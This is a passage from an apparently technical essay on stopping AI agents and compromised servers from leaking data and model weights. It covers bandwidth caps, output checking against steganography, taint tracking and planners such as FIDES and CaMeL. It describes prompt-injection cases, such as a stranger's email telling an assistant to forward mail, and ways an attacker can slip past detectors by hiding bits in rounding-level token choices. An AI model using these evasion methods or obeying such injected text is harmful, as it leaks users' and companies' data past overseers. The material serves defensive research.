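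At one bit per second, a terabyte would take about 250,000 years to leave, but a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes. The Orange Book was mostly concerned with documents, for which one bit per second is slow but not negligible. The same limit protects model weights far better because they are much larger.

### Bandwidth caps around model weights

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Most were standard practice elsewhere, but Anthropic singled out its "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as more specific to protecting model weights. These controls limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft.

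Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for the limit. It describes a future goal of setting the limit low enough that an attacker who had largely taken over the company's systems would still struggle to get the weights out before being detected. Anthropic also found that imposing limits forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which is the inventory problem again.

How low a cap can go depends on how much the model has to send to its users. Redwood Research's February 2024 essay *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* made an optimistic case that a company's best model may generate only about as many tokens in its lifetime as it has parameters, because a developer that expected to generate vastly more text than it used in training would probably have done better to spend more on training. The author gave upload limits about a 25% chance of cheaply stopping any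 theft short of a physical break-in, and about a 60% chance of being a useful layer of defence.

The ratio is much worse for a popular model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a one-terabyte model whose servers send out about a terabyte of traffic a day. If an attacker could use all the data allowed under a cap high enough for that traffic, they could take out the weights in about a day.

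The provider can also compress replies before they cross the boundary. Redwood Research suggests placing a weaker model, one the company could accept losing, on both sides. The inner system then needs to send only enough information to correct the weaker model's predictions. In 2026 experiments, Rinberg and colleagues asked a model to shorten its answers and then encoded them this way, reducing them to about 3% of their original size. At that rate, a terabyte of daily traffic becomes 30 gigabytes and the theft takes about 33 days. However, users would receive the shorter answers, and the provider would pay for the extra computing.

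*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a draft standard, includes a stricter form of the cap. It sets out what a company would need to resist the most capable states, with readiness planned for 2028 or 2029. Every system that handles the weights sits in a closed zone, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. The limit is meant to hold even if an attacker evades every other control and nobody notices the attempt. To stay under it, a company could remove the model's written reasoning or combine results before sending them.

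Thiergart and colleagues state that the method relies on the weights being much larger than the outputs that must leave, and that a company needs other controls if they are not. The company would also have to use encrypted physical media for any transfer between sites that exceeds the limit, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several locations.

### Why ordinary text has room for hidden data

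A cap limits the total amount of data that can leave, but an attacker inside the boundary may be able to hide stolen data in replies that the cap has to allow. Hiding one message inside another that looks innocent is called steganography.

Text from a language model is well suited to hiding data because the model usually has more than one acceptable way to continue. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and ordinary software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A reply might read "the launch will slip to May" or "the launch will move to May", and no reader could tell which one an uncompromised system would have produced. If an attacker controls the choice, each choice between two equally good options can carry one bit. A long reply contains many such choices, though a fixed form or a list of dates contains few.

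Content inspection finds little in such a reply, because nothing in its wording is sensitive. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem implying that, if standard cryptography is sound, a well-designed hidden message can get past any practical filter.

### Checking replies against a trusted copy

The owner of a model has an advantage that an ordinary filter lacks, since it can run the same model again. In their 2025 paper, Rinberg and colleagues use this to check for tampering by a compromised server:

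1. A gateway records each prompt, each reply and the seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during generation.
2. An isolated server takes a random sample of these records and runs a trusted copy of the model with the same seeds.
3. The isolated server compares each token in the reply with the token that the seed should have produced.
4. The security team investigates significant differences. The provider can also hold back replies until they pass.

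Checking a reply takes less computing time than writing it, because the trusted copy can process all the tokens at once instead of producing them one at a time. The sample has to be unpredictable, or the attacker could hide data only in replies that nobody will check.

Every token should in principle match exactly, but computers round numbers, so the same sum done in a different order can come out slightly different. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model outputs. The checker therefore has to accept any token that rounding could plausibly have produced, and the attacker can hide data by choosing among the accepted tokens.

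This limits the leak. If the checker would accept *A* different tokens at some position, the attacker can send at most log₂ *A* bits there, and the limit for the whole reply is the sum over all positions. Rinberg and colleagues approximate their results by assuming that about 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one. A 500-token reply could then leak at most 10 bits, one at each of 10 positions. Without any check, an attacker could choose every token from a vocabulary of 100,000 and send about 8,300 bits in a reply of the same length.

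In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, the measured limit was below 0.5% of the information that unchecked replies could carry. That would slow a theft at least 200-fold, so stealing a terabyte would take more than 200 days instead of one. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as under 1% in their summary and 0.01% in the body of the paper, a large difference for anyone reviewing the alarms. The limit depends on the attacker being unable to tamper with the logs or the checking server, or to use side channels such as the timing of replies.

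False alarms were a serious problem in a later test. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that between 41% and 87% of honest replies contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model. When set to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, the 2025 detector gave a false alarm on nearly every series of 250 honest replies. It also missed an attacker who did not know the seeds. The 2025 paper had left operators to decide how to combine evidence from many tokens, so this tested one simple way of doing it.

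The newer method keeps a running score that rises when a reply contains mismatches that rounding does not easily explain, and falls otherwise. It raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The threshold is set so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1%, however long the monitoring runs, provided the prompts, model and software stay similar to those used for calibration. On all four models tested, the method caught every simulated attack in which the attacker lacked the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms.

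An attacker who knows the seeds can make the changes look more like rounding errors. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues detected some of these attacks every time but never detected others within 250 replies. Some of the undetected attacks leaked about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take more than 250 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit key would take fewer than 9,000.

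Output checking protects against a tampered server, but not against a model that leaks data while running normally. If the office assistant obeys the hidden instruction in the Project X email, a trusted copy given the same email and seed will write the same message to the stranger, and the check will pass.

### Metering an ordinary agent

Few companies have model weights to guard, but a simple cap on outgoing data can still stop bulk copying. In the Grok Build test, a limit of a few megabytes on all outgoing traffic would have allowed the calls to the model and cut off the repository upload near the start.

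Suppose the "payments" agent's bug fixes rarely exceed 50 kilobytes. The repository gateway could refuse larger pushes, and refuse all further pushes once a task has sent 500 kilobytes. The second limit matters because an agent can split a large file into small pieces. Copies of the agent also need a shared limit because, as Rinberg and colleagues point out, 10,000 servers could each leak one ten-thousandth of a model. With these limits, the 100-megabyte customer table could not leave through the repository in one task, although a few hundred customers' records could. The limits would also block some legitimate changes, such as a push that adds a large test file, and somebody would have to approve them.

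Limiting how much can leave helps less with the office assistant. The company could cap how many messages the assistant sends and to how many people, which would stop it from forwarding the whole mailbox. But any cap that allows a useful summary would also let through the most damaging sentence in the Project X emails. Controlling that sentence requires software that tracks which email it came from and who is allowed to read it.

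## Labelling data and tracking where it goes

Information-flow control (IFC) keeps a record of where an agent's data came from. A filter that reads only a finished summary of emails has no record of which email each sentence came from. In IFC, software labels data when it enters the agent, passes the label on to whatever the agent makes from that data, and checks the label before anything leaves. The check ignores the wording, so it treats a quotation, a paraphrase and a translation alike.

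The computer scientist Dorothy Denning formalized the idea of labelling and tracking data in 1976, for files and program variables. Applying it to agents is difficult because nobody can reliably follow a piece of data through a language model. The software therefore has to assume that the model's output could contain anything the model has read, which makes the agent safer but much less useful.

### Labels and how they combine

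The simplest scheme has two labels, public and secret. Public data may flow into a secret file, but secret data may not flow into a public one. Anything made from both is secret. Copilot does something similar when a file it generates inherits the highest sensitivity label among its sources.

Denning's model allows any set of labels that forms a lattice. In a lattice, some labels are stricter than others, and some pairs may have no order between them. Any two labels still have a join, which is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both.

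In an office, a more useful label is the list of people who may read the data. In an example from Costa and colleagues, A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. The join, written ⊔, is the overlap between the lists:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Anything derived from both documents may go only to B and C. Sending it to A could reveal something from the second document, and sending it to D could reveal something from the first. Combining data can shorten the list of readers, which makes the label stricter, but can never lengthen it.

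Integrity labels record who could have influenced the data, and they combine in the opposite way to lists of permitted readers. If A, B and C could have written to one document and B, C and D to the other, all four could have influenced the result. With only two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted, a mixture of the two is untrusted. An agent's data usually carries both a confidentiality label and an integrity label, because the list of readers doesn't show who could have tampered with the data.

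Somebody has to supply the original labels. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its readers, though they note that someone may have shared it more widely. Parts of one item can have different labels. For example, mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so the software might label the address as trusted but not the body of the email.

### The tracking loop

Taint tracking means marking data at its source and carrying the mark to whatever the agent computes from it. Costa and colleagues first describe it for a plain agent, which puts every tool result straight into the conversation. The program around the model keeps one label for the whole conversation:

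1. The program normally labels its own instructions and the user's request as trusted and public.
2. When a tool returns a result, code wrapped around the tool labels it.
3. The program adds the result to the conversation. The conversation's new label is the join of its old label and the result's label.
4. The program sends the conversation to the model. Everything the model writes takes the conversation's label.
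5. If the model requests a tool call, the choice of tool and each of its inputs carry that label too.
6. Ordinary code compares the label with the policy for that tool, and runs the tool only if the call complies. Otherwise it can tell the model that the call failed, so the agent can try something else.
7. The new result's label also includes the labels of the call and of any stored data that the tool read. The loop then returns to step 3.

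Most of the difficulty comes from step 4. In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow a value as it moves from one variable to another. It can't do this inside a language model, because any part of the conversation may influence any part of the reply. The program therefore labels the whole reply as if everything in the conversation had influenced it. After the office assistant reads a confidential email, the program labels every later reply in that conversation confidential, even one about lunch.

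The label check doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. A hidden instruction can cause the model to request a harmful call, but it cannot change the label or the code that checks it.

### Two rules for outgoing calls

Costa and colleagues propose two basic policies:

- **Trusted action:** a tool with real consequences may run only if no untrusted data could have influenced the choice of tool or its inputs.
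- **Permitted readers:** a tool may send data only if everyone who will receive it is on the data's list of readers.

Suppose the office assistant's company trusts email from its own staff but not from outsiders. The assistant searches for Project X and finds three emails, two from colleagues called Ana and Ben and one from the stranger. The conversation's label changes as each one arrives:

| What enters the conversation | Who may read the item | Who may read the conversation | Is the conversation trusted? |
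|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Anyone | Anyone | Yes |
| Ana's email to the user and the manager | Ana, the user, the manager | Ana, the user, the manager | Yes |
| Ben's email to the user and the manager | Ben, the user, the manager | The user, the manager | Yes |
| The stranger's email to the user | The stranger, the user | The user | No |

The assistant could send its summary to the manager under both rules when the conversation contained only the two colleagues' emails. Once the stranger's email arrives, both rules block any email to the stranger or the manager. The stranger can no longer steal the user's mail, but can still stop the assistant from finishing its task just by writing to the user.

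Each rule blocks some emails that the other allows. Suppose the stranger copies in the manager, making the manager a permitted reader of all three emails. The hidden instruction could then make the assistant falsely tell the manager that the project is on schedule. The reader rule would allow this message, but the trusted-action rule would block it. Now suppose there is no stranger, and the assistant mistakenly addresses the email to a client who shares the manager's first name. The trusted-action rule would allow that email because no outsider influenced it, but the reader rule would block it.

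Requiring both rules gives the strongest protection, but it also blocks some things users clearly want. If Ben had written only to the user, the reader rule would stop the summary from reaching the manager, even though the user asked for it to be sent. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, therefore let a tool send data if the call passes either rule. They treat a request made in a trusted conversation as a deliberate decision to share. The drawback is that the client who shares the manager's first name would now get the summary.

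The rules also differ in how well they protect against an agent with a goal of its own. Costa et al. and Kolluri et al. both assume that the model is trustworthy and only the data it reads may be hostile. If the model itself is untrustworthy, the trusted-action rule gives little protection, because a bad idea that starts in the model carries no untrusted label. The reader rule still applies, as long as the model cannot get around the software that keeps the lists.

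Labels could also catch the leak that content inspection missed in the "payments" repository. Suppose only support staff may read the customer table, but every developer can read the agent's branch. If the agent reads a customer's record and then describes the customer's problem in a code comment, the reader rule blocks the push, whatever words the agent used. But a plain agent could not push anything else after reading that record either, even an unrelated bug fix.

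### What tracking guarantees

The strictest standard for keeping secrets is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. A system has noninterference if changing its secrets, while keeping its public inputs the same, never changes the outputs an outsider sees. Many useful systems don't meet this standard. A login page, for example, has to respond differently to right and wrong passwords, so its response always reveals something about the password.

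Taint tracking provides a weaker guarantee called explicit secrecy. A run satisfies it if outsiders would have seen no difference had the agent taken the same steps with different secrets. This rules out copying a secret into a public message, but it does not cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of steps.

Suppose the assistant posts a status update on a public page at six every evening. One day it opens a confidential email at five, and the reader rule blocks the post. No confidential text has left the company, but anyone who knows the routine can guess that something confidential arrived. Computer scientists call this an implicit flow, and in this case the control itself caused it.

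Implicit flows also matter in practice. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can reveal private facts through what it chooses to do, without writing any of them down. Explicit secrecy also does not cover the timing of requests or the size of network packets.

Costa and colleagues chose the weaker guarantee because enforcing noninterference would essentially mean banning any action with publicly visible effects once the agent has used a tool that may read secrets.

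A monitor that watches a single run also cannot enforce noninterference exactly. In the example of the missing post, the record of the run contains no forbidden message. The leak is visible only by comparison with another run, in which the confidential email never arrived and the post went out as usual. Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that watches one run, and can stop it, can enforce only rules whose violation appears at a definite point in that run. Noninterference concerns sets of runs, and in 2008 Michael Clarkson and Schneider named such requirements "hyperproperties". A monitor can approximate noninterference by enforcing a stricter rule, but it will then stop some harmless runs.

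Checking a program before it runs avoids this obstacle, because the check can cover every possible run. In 1977, *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* described a check, simple enough for most compilers of the time, that could prove a program's public results never depend on its confidential inputs. But the check needs the whole program in advance, and a plain agent doesn't have one, since the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last.

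*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) avoids this problem by making the model write a complete plan before any tool runs. The plan uses a small language with six kinds of step, and a checker tracks the labels through it. When the plan contains a condition, every step in both branches inherits the condition's label. For example, if a plan would send a public message only when a confidential email mentions a sale, the sending step becomes confidential and the checker rejects the plan.

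This catches implicit flows that a plain taint tracker would miss, though not leaks through timing. However, on a standard set of agent tasks, turning on the label checks cut the agent's completion rate from 53.0% to 29.0%. Girrens and Wang attribute most of the drop to the integrity checks, since many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on outside information.

### The cost to a plain agent

That set of tasks was AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. It also has 36 attacker goals that researchers can plant in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues used it to test a plain agent running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with and without label checks.

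The checks reduced the number of successful injections from 152 to zero. The benchmark's own scoring still counted 20 successes with the checks in place, but Costa and colleagues inspected these and rejected them all. Some were calls that the checks had blocked. Others were actions that the policies allowed, or changes to the agent's text that did not alter its actions. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policies, though some still had an effect.

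The labels in this test were also unusually good, because the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from, and the checks will not stop an instruction in a source that the company wrongly trusts.

The effect on usefulness varied widely between settings. The figures are the percentages of user tasks that the agent completed:

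| Setting | No attack, no checks | No attack, with checks | Under attack, no checks | Under attack, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 62.8 | 43.4 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 73.5 | 66.4 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 84.0 | 37.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 67.6 | 9.5 |

The travel agent lost little because the policies let many of its tools run after it had read untrusted data, provided the data went only to permitted readers. The banking agent lost the most, because many of its tasks require it to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trusted-action rule is meant to prevent. More precise tracking would not make these tasks possible, since the untrusted data does determine what the agent does. Someone would have to decide to trust each file.

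Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like this one are unfair to the checks. The unchecked agent in the comparison acts without anyone's permission, whereas many real products ask a person before taking any consequential action. They therefore compared an agent that asks every time with one that uses taint tracking and asks only when a check fails. This table gives the percentage of AgentDojo tasks each agent completed with different numbers of approvals:

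| Model | When the agent asks | No approvals | At most one per task | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Before every consequential action | 28.0 | 63.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | Only when a check fails | 38.4 | 66.6 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | Before every consequential action | 35.1 | 63.2 | 72.3 |
| GPT-5 | Only when a check fails | 43.4 | 66.2 | 72.3 |

By this measure, tracking increases what an agent can do unattended by eight to ten percentage points. With one approval per task, the advantage shrinks to about three points. No users took part in the experiment. The researchers counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would approve the legitimate ones and stop the attacks, but real users would sometimes get this wrong.

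The table also suggests that a better model doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5 is much more capable than GPT-4o, but with tracking and no approvals its completion rate was only five points higher. A newer model would face the same restriction, because a plain agent's conversation picks up the same labels however capable the model is. Planners that hide restricted data in variables, outside the conversation, lose much less performance.

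Narrower rules also interfere less with harmless tasks. Shim and colleagues built a defence that protects particular records, such as a person's medical details, from people who ask an agent for them. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the alternatives they tested, and leaked at most 3.3% of the protected items. However, it does not address prompt injection. It also relies on a separate model to decide whether an outgoing message reveals a protected record, so it loses some of the certainty that makes label checks attractive.

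### Marking too much

Label creep is the steady spread of restrictive labels. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) defines it as occurring when the output of every operation that sensitive information contributes to is also marked as sensitive. Eventually the system can do little useful work, because the rules block harmless actions along with harmful ones.

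Agents are especially prone to label creep because they retain what they read. A join never makes a label less strict, so an agent's label can only stay the same or get stricter until someone relaxes it or the agent starts afresh. Under the reader rule, if the office assistant opens an email from the personnel department to the user, it can't send anything to anyone else for the rest of that session. If it saves notes from the session and reads them the next day, the restriction applies again.

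Labels also spread between agents. Gregory and colleagues simulated groups of agents that pass data to one another. If one agent sends restricted data to another through a third, the agent in the middle takes on the label, even though it only forwarded the message. In one simulation, five agents shared tasks of 20 tool calls each, and four of the calls in each task introduced sensitive data. The share of calls under a sensitive label was about five percentage points higher when messages went through a central coordinator than when agents communicated directly.

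These simulations show that the arrangement of agents affects how far labels spread. Even the best arrangement they tested did not stop the spread, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a safe way to relax labels. The simulations did not run a language model, and the researchers counted labelled calls as a stand-in for lost usefulness, so the results do not show how many real tasks would fail.

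Another approach tracks influence more precisely. Costa and colleagues describe a method from earlier research that estimates which messages in a conversation influenced the model's reply. The program then generates the reply again from those messages alone, so the new reply needs only their labels. If the reply about lunch did not depend on the confidential email, it could be sent. The extra model runs take time, and Kim and colleagues warn that this makes such methods impractical for agents that must respond quickly.

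### Losing the mark

The opposite error is to let restricted data travel without its label. TaintDroid, a tracking system for Android phones introduced in 2010, shows how tracking works when software can follow the data itself. It labelled private information at its source and followed the label through a running app, so it could detect private data leaving the phone. Like the agent trackers, it tracked direct copying but not implicit flows.

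Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, explain why TaintDroid's approach doesn't carry over to agents. TaintDroid could follow values through a phone's memory because a program handles them in a fixed, traceable way. A language model can rewrite a text completely, or use it to choose an action without repeating any of it. The agent may also store the text and use it in another session. A tracker that looks for copied words will miss many of these flows. Wang and colleagues likewise observe that unsafe behaviour can arise from influence as well as from content.

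NeuroTaint, the system that Cai and colleagues built, examines an agent's log and tries to work out which sources affected which outgoing actions. It handles the three cases differently:

- **Rewritten text:** It first looks for a marker that it planted in the source, then for shared wording, and then for similar meaning. It also compares long documents piece by piece, because one relevant paragraph can get lost in a long page.
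- **Influence on a decision:** If it finds no trace of the source's content in the action, it replaces the source with a neutral text such as "No relevant information found." It then asks a model whether the agent would still have taken the same action.
- **Memory:** It stores the labels alongside each saved note and restores them when an agent retrieves the note, even days later.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios that they built from 20 real agent frameworks. They designed half of these so that data from an untrusted source would reach or influence a sensitive action. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these 200 flows (93.5%). It also raised 16 false alarms on the other 200 scenarios, so 92.1% of its alarms were correct.

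Most of the flows that NeuroTaint missed involved reworded text. It found every flow that left copied text or a planted marker, but missed 10 of the 85 that it could recognise only by their meaning. It also missed 3 of the 40 cases in which the source influenced a decision without leaving its content behind.

For comparison, Cai and colleagues tested a detector based on FIDES, the tracking system that Costa and colleagues developed. It missed 92 flows and raised 106 false alarms. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the test measured whether a detector could identify the flows that really occurred, while FIDES is designed to block risky calls by treating influence as present wherever it is possible. The result is better read as showing how much a cautious tracker over-marks, and how much any tracker misses when it covers only one session.

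As with content inspection, a false-alarm rate of 8% would be a serious problem in an ordinary office, where leaks are rare. A second model can help by checking what the first system flags. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed everything NeuroTaint had flagged, it dismissed all 16 false alarms but only 8 of the 187 real flows.

NeuroTaint's checks add only about a quarter of a second per run of a scenario, but their main limitation is that they examine finished logs, so the data may already have left. An overseer could use NeuroTaint to investigate a leak, identify its source, and decide where the live rules need to be stricter, but it cannot replace the check before the tool call. Because it relies on similarity scores and a model's judgement, it also doesn't offer the kind of guarantee that Costa and colleagues' policies do.

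Memory is the easiest of the three cases to fix in a live system, because the software controls both the writing and the reading of notes. According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. If the office assistant saved a note on Monday based on the stranger's email, the note would no longer be labelled untrusted on Tuesday. MemLineage stores the label with the note and digitally signs both, so later tampering with the label can be detected.

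The planning system that Girrens and Wang built also stores labels with saved results. They adapted AgentDojo so that later requests depended on earlier ones, and only 0.2% of attacks succeeded. When a later request needed an available saved result, the agent retrieved it 89.9% of the time. The agent completed 35.3% of tasks with the label checks on, compared with 62.5% with them off, so keeping labels across sessions also lets label creep carry over from one session to the next.

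Even a good tracker will sometimes lose a label, so it matters how much protection remains when it does. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a defence that combined taint tracking with strict policy checks and human approval. As the tracker's coverage fell from 60% to zero, the harm score for one type of attack rose from 0.39 to 0.69. It rose no further because the policy checks still worked without the tracker.

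A version with weaker policy checks did worse. Its designers could save reviewers' time by sending only the most severe actions to a person and leaving slightly less severe ones to the software. This was reasonable while tracking worked, but when tracking failed, it raised the rate of severe harmful actions from 1.7% to 7.7% because nobody was reviewing the actions the tracker should have caught.

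## Designing agents so that forbidden flows cannot occur

Labels spread through a plain agent because the same model reads the data and decides what to do next. An agent can avoid this by never passing untrusted text to the model that plans, or by giving the code that handles restricted data no way to send that data anywhere.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and anything else a stranger might have written, and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, runs the tools and passes material between the two models.

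The privileged model must never receive free text from the quarantined model, because an injection could put new instructions in that text. The controller therefore stores each piece of untrusted text under a name, such as $VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name. To summarise an email, the privileged model sends the controller commands to fetch it, store it as $VAR1 and summarise $VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. When the privileged model sends a command to display $VAR2, the controller shows the user the summary.

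Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is exactly one of them and pass it on.

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The summary could also contain a message that persuades the user to hand over private data.

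### The office assistant's tool calls

Costa and colleagues call this use of names variable passing. When a tool returns a result, the program around the model stores it under a new name and adds only the name to the conversation. If the model uses that name in a later tool call, the program substitutes the stored value just before running the tool.

With an isolated model available as a tool, the office assistant could handle the Project X request in three calls:

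| Tool call the planner writes | What the program does | What the planner receives |
|---|---|---|
| `read_emails(search="Project X")` | Fetches all three emails, including the stranger's | The name `#emails` |
| `query_llm("Summarise progress", #emails)` | Has the isolated model read the emails and write a summary | The name `#summary` |
| `send_email(to=manager, body=#summary)` | Inserts the summary and sends the message | A confirmation |

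The stranger's instruction reaches only the isolated model, which cannot send email. The planner chooses the tool and the recipient using only the user's request.

In a plain agent, the stranger's email caused both label rules to block the message to the manager. Here the planner's conversation stays trusted, so the call can pass the trusted-action rule if the company applies that rule only to the choice of tool and recipient, not to the body of the message. The call still fails the reader rule, because the summary draws on an email that only the user and the stranger may read. The assistant can finish the job if the company requires the call to pass only one of the two rules, as Costa and colleagues did for email in their tests. If the company requires both, the stranger's email can still block the summary.

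Some requests do not fit this pattern. If a user asks an agent to complete today's tasks from a to-do list, the agent cannot choose its tools until it has read the list. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data dependent.

### FIDES: hiding only what would raise the label

Hiding every result limits the planner unnecessarily. FIDES, the planner that Costa and colleagues built, hides a result only when adding it to the conversation would make the conversation's label stricter. It can decide this separately for each field in a result. If a company trusts its staff's emails, and only integrity labels count, the planner sees Ana's and Ben's messages in full but gets a variable name in place of the stranger's message. If the conversation is already untrusted, FIDES shows further untrusted results, because hiding them would no longer protect anything.

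The planner can also open a variable and read it, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label. To limit the cost, FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to a type, such as yes or no. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a calendar entry if any of three recent emails asks for a meeting:

1. The planner fetches the emails, which FIDES hides.
2. It asks the isolated model whether they contain a meeting request, and allows only yes or no.
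3. It opens the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks the isolated model to extract the date, time and participants into a new hidden variable.
5. It passes that variable to the calendar tool.

The software that generates the isolated model's text enforces the restriction, so an injected email cannot turn the answer in step 2 into a paragraph of instructions. FIDES records the type as part of the label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted free text. A choice from a fixed list, such as "schedule a meeting" or "forward the email", carries slightly more information, but the amount is still bounded.

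A yes-or-no answer lets untrusted text influence the planner by at most one bit. That is too little to carry an instruction, but a stranger who can change the answer still decides whether an event goes into the user's calendar, and also supplies the details in step 4. The policy therefore has to account for the actions each answer can trigger.

### What FIDES could and could not finish

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with label checks on, using GPT-4o and then o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. They also sorted the tasks by hand to find those whose plan depends on the data. All figures are percentages of user tasks:

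| Setting | Completed with GPT-4o | Completed with o1 | Tasks whose plan depends on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 41.0 | 68.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 52.5 | 56.2 | 43.8 |
| Slack | 47.6 | 54.3 | 42.9 |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the plain agent with the same kind of checks, and 16 points more when both used o1. The exception was travel. Many travel tools are allowed to run on untrusted data, so hiding the data brought little benefit, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. Using o1 removed most of the resulting loss.

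A stronger model cannot finish the tasks that the rules are meant to block, such as the banking tasks that take their instructions from a file. With o1, FIDES completed 56.2% of banking tasks, exactly the share whose plan does not depend on the data. An o1 agent with no checks averaged about 84% across the four settings, compared with about 61% for FIDES. Restricted answers might recover some of the difference, but Costa and colleagues did not enable them in these tests.

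No attack violated the policies when checks were on. With checks off, FIDES let 21 attacks through, because nothing stopped the planner from opening an untrusted variable and then continuing to act. A simpler planner that could not open variables let no attacks through even without checks, but it could do much less.

The totals are less reassuring because they include some tasks that the agent completed without seeing all the relevant information. One user asked the agent to change a password if a recent transaction looked suspicious. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions, so the planner changed the password based only on the amounts and dates. This broke no rule, but a planner that acts on partial evidence may also act when it shouldn't. In the travel setting, GPT-4o sometimes picked the highly rated hotel without access to any ratings, and AgentDojo counted these lucky guesses as successes.

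### The right tool with the wrong address

Keeping untrusted text away from the planner protects the choice of tools, but the text can still corrupt the tools' inputs. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes this flaw, which Google DeepMind researchers found in the Dual LLM pattern. For example, a user might ask the assistant to send Bob a document and say that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to look up the address and send the document. But the quarantined model extracts the address from the notes, and an injection there can make it return a stranger's address instead.

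Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, distinguish two protections. Control-flow integrity means that the planner fixes which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means that untrusted data cannot manipulate the inputs to those tools or the values that determine whether those conditions are met. The Dual LLM pattern provides only control-flow integrity. In Bob's case, the document still goes to the wrong person even though the planner chose every step.

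DeepMind's answer was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. In Bob's case, the notes are untrusted, so the address that the quarantined model extracts from them is untrusted too. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool. A policy for sending email might allow trusted recipients and ask the user about any others.

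CaMeL writes the whole program before any tool runs, while FIDES chooses one call at a time. CaMeL's plans can therefore be checked in advance, and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) does this by converting each plan into a map of every state it could pass through. A standard checking program then tests the map against rules such as "whenever the agent sends a direct message, the recipient must be trusted". If the plan breaks a rule, the checking program returns the offending sequence of steps, and the planner can try to repair the plan before running it.

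The method can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL is not built to express, so the result shows what the extension adds but is little evidence of how well CaMeL enforces rules it can express.

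Advance checking is weaker for rules about who may read data, which matter most for controlling outbound data. CaMeLoT covered 22 of the 28 integrity policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo, but it mostly left rules about permitted readers to CaMeL's checks during the run. Who can open a shared file, for example, may be unknown until the agent reaches it.

### Two meanings of "capability"

In CaMeL, a capability is a tag on a piece of data. Much like the labels in FIDES, it records where the data came from and who may read it. In an older, almost opposite sense from the 1960s, a capability is an unforgeable token that lets the code holding it use something. In the version called object capabilities, the token is an ordinary value in a program. For example, code can open files in a folder only if it has received a value representing that folder.

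The two kinds of capability suit different problems. CaMeL's interpreter has to track data and check each point where it might leave. With object capabilities, the overseer decides in advance what each piece of code can reach, so a function that receives only a customer's record cannot send it anywhere.

### TACIT: letting the compiler refuse

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, built a system called TACIT on this idea. The agent writes short programs instead of calling tools directly. The programs are in Scala 3, a programming language whose compiler can track which capabilities each piece of code holds. The compiler checks each program before it runs and rejects any that break the rules.

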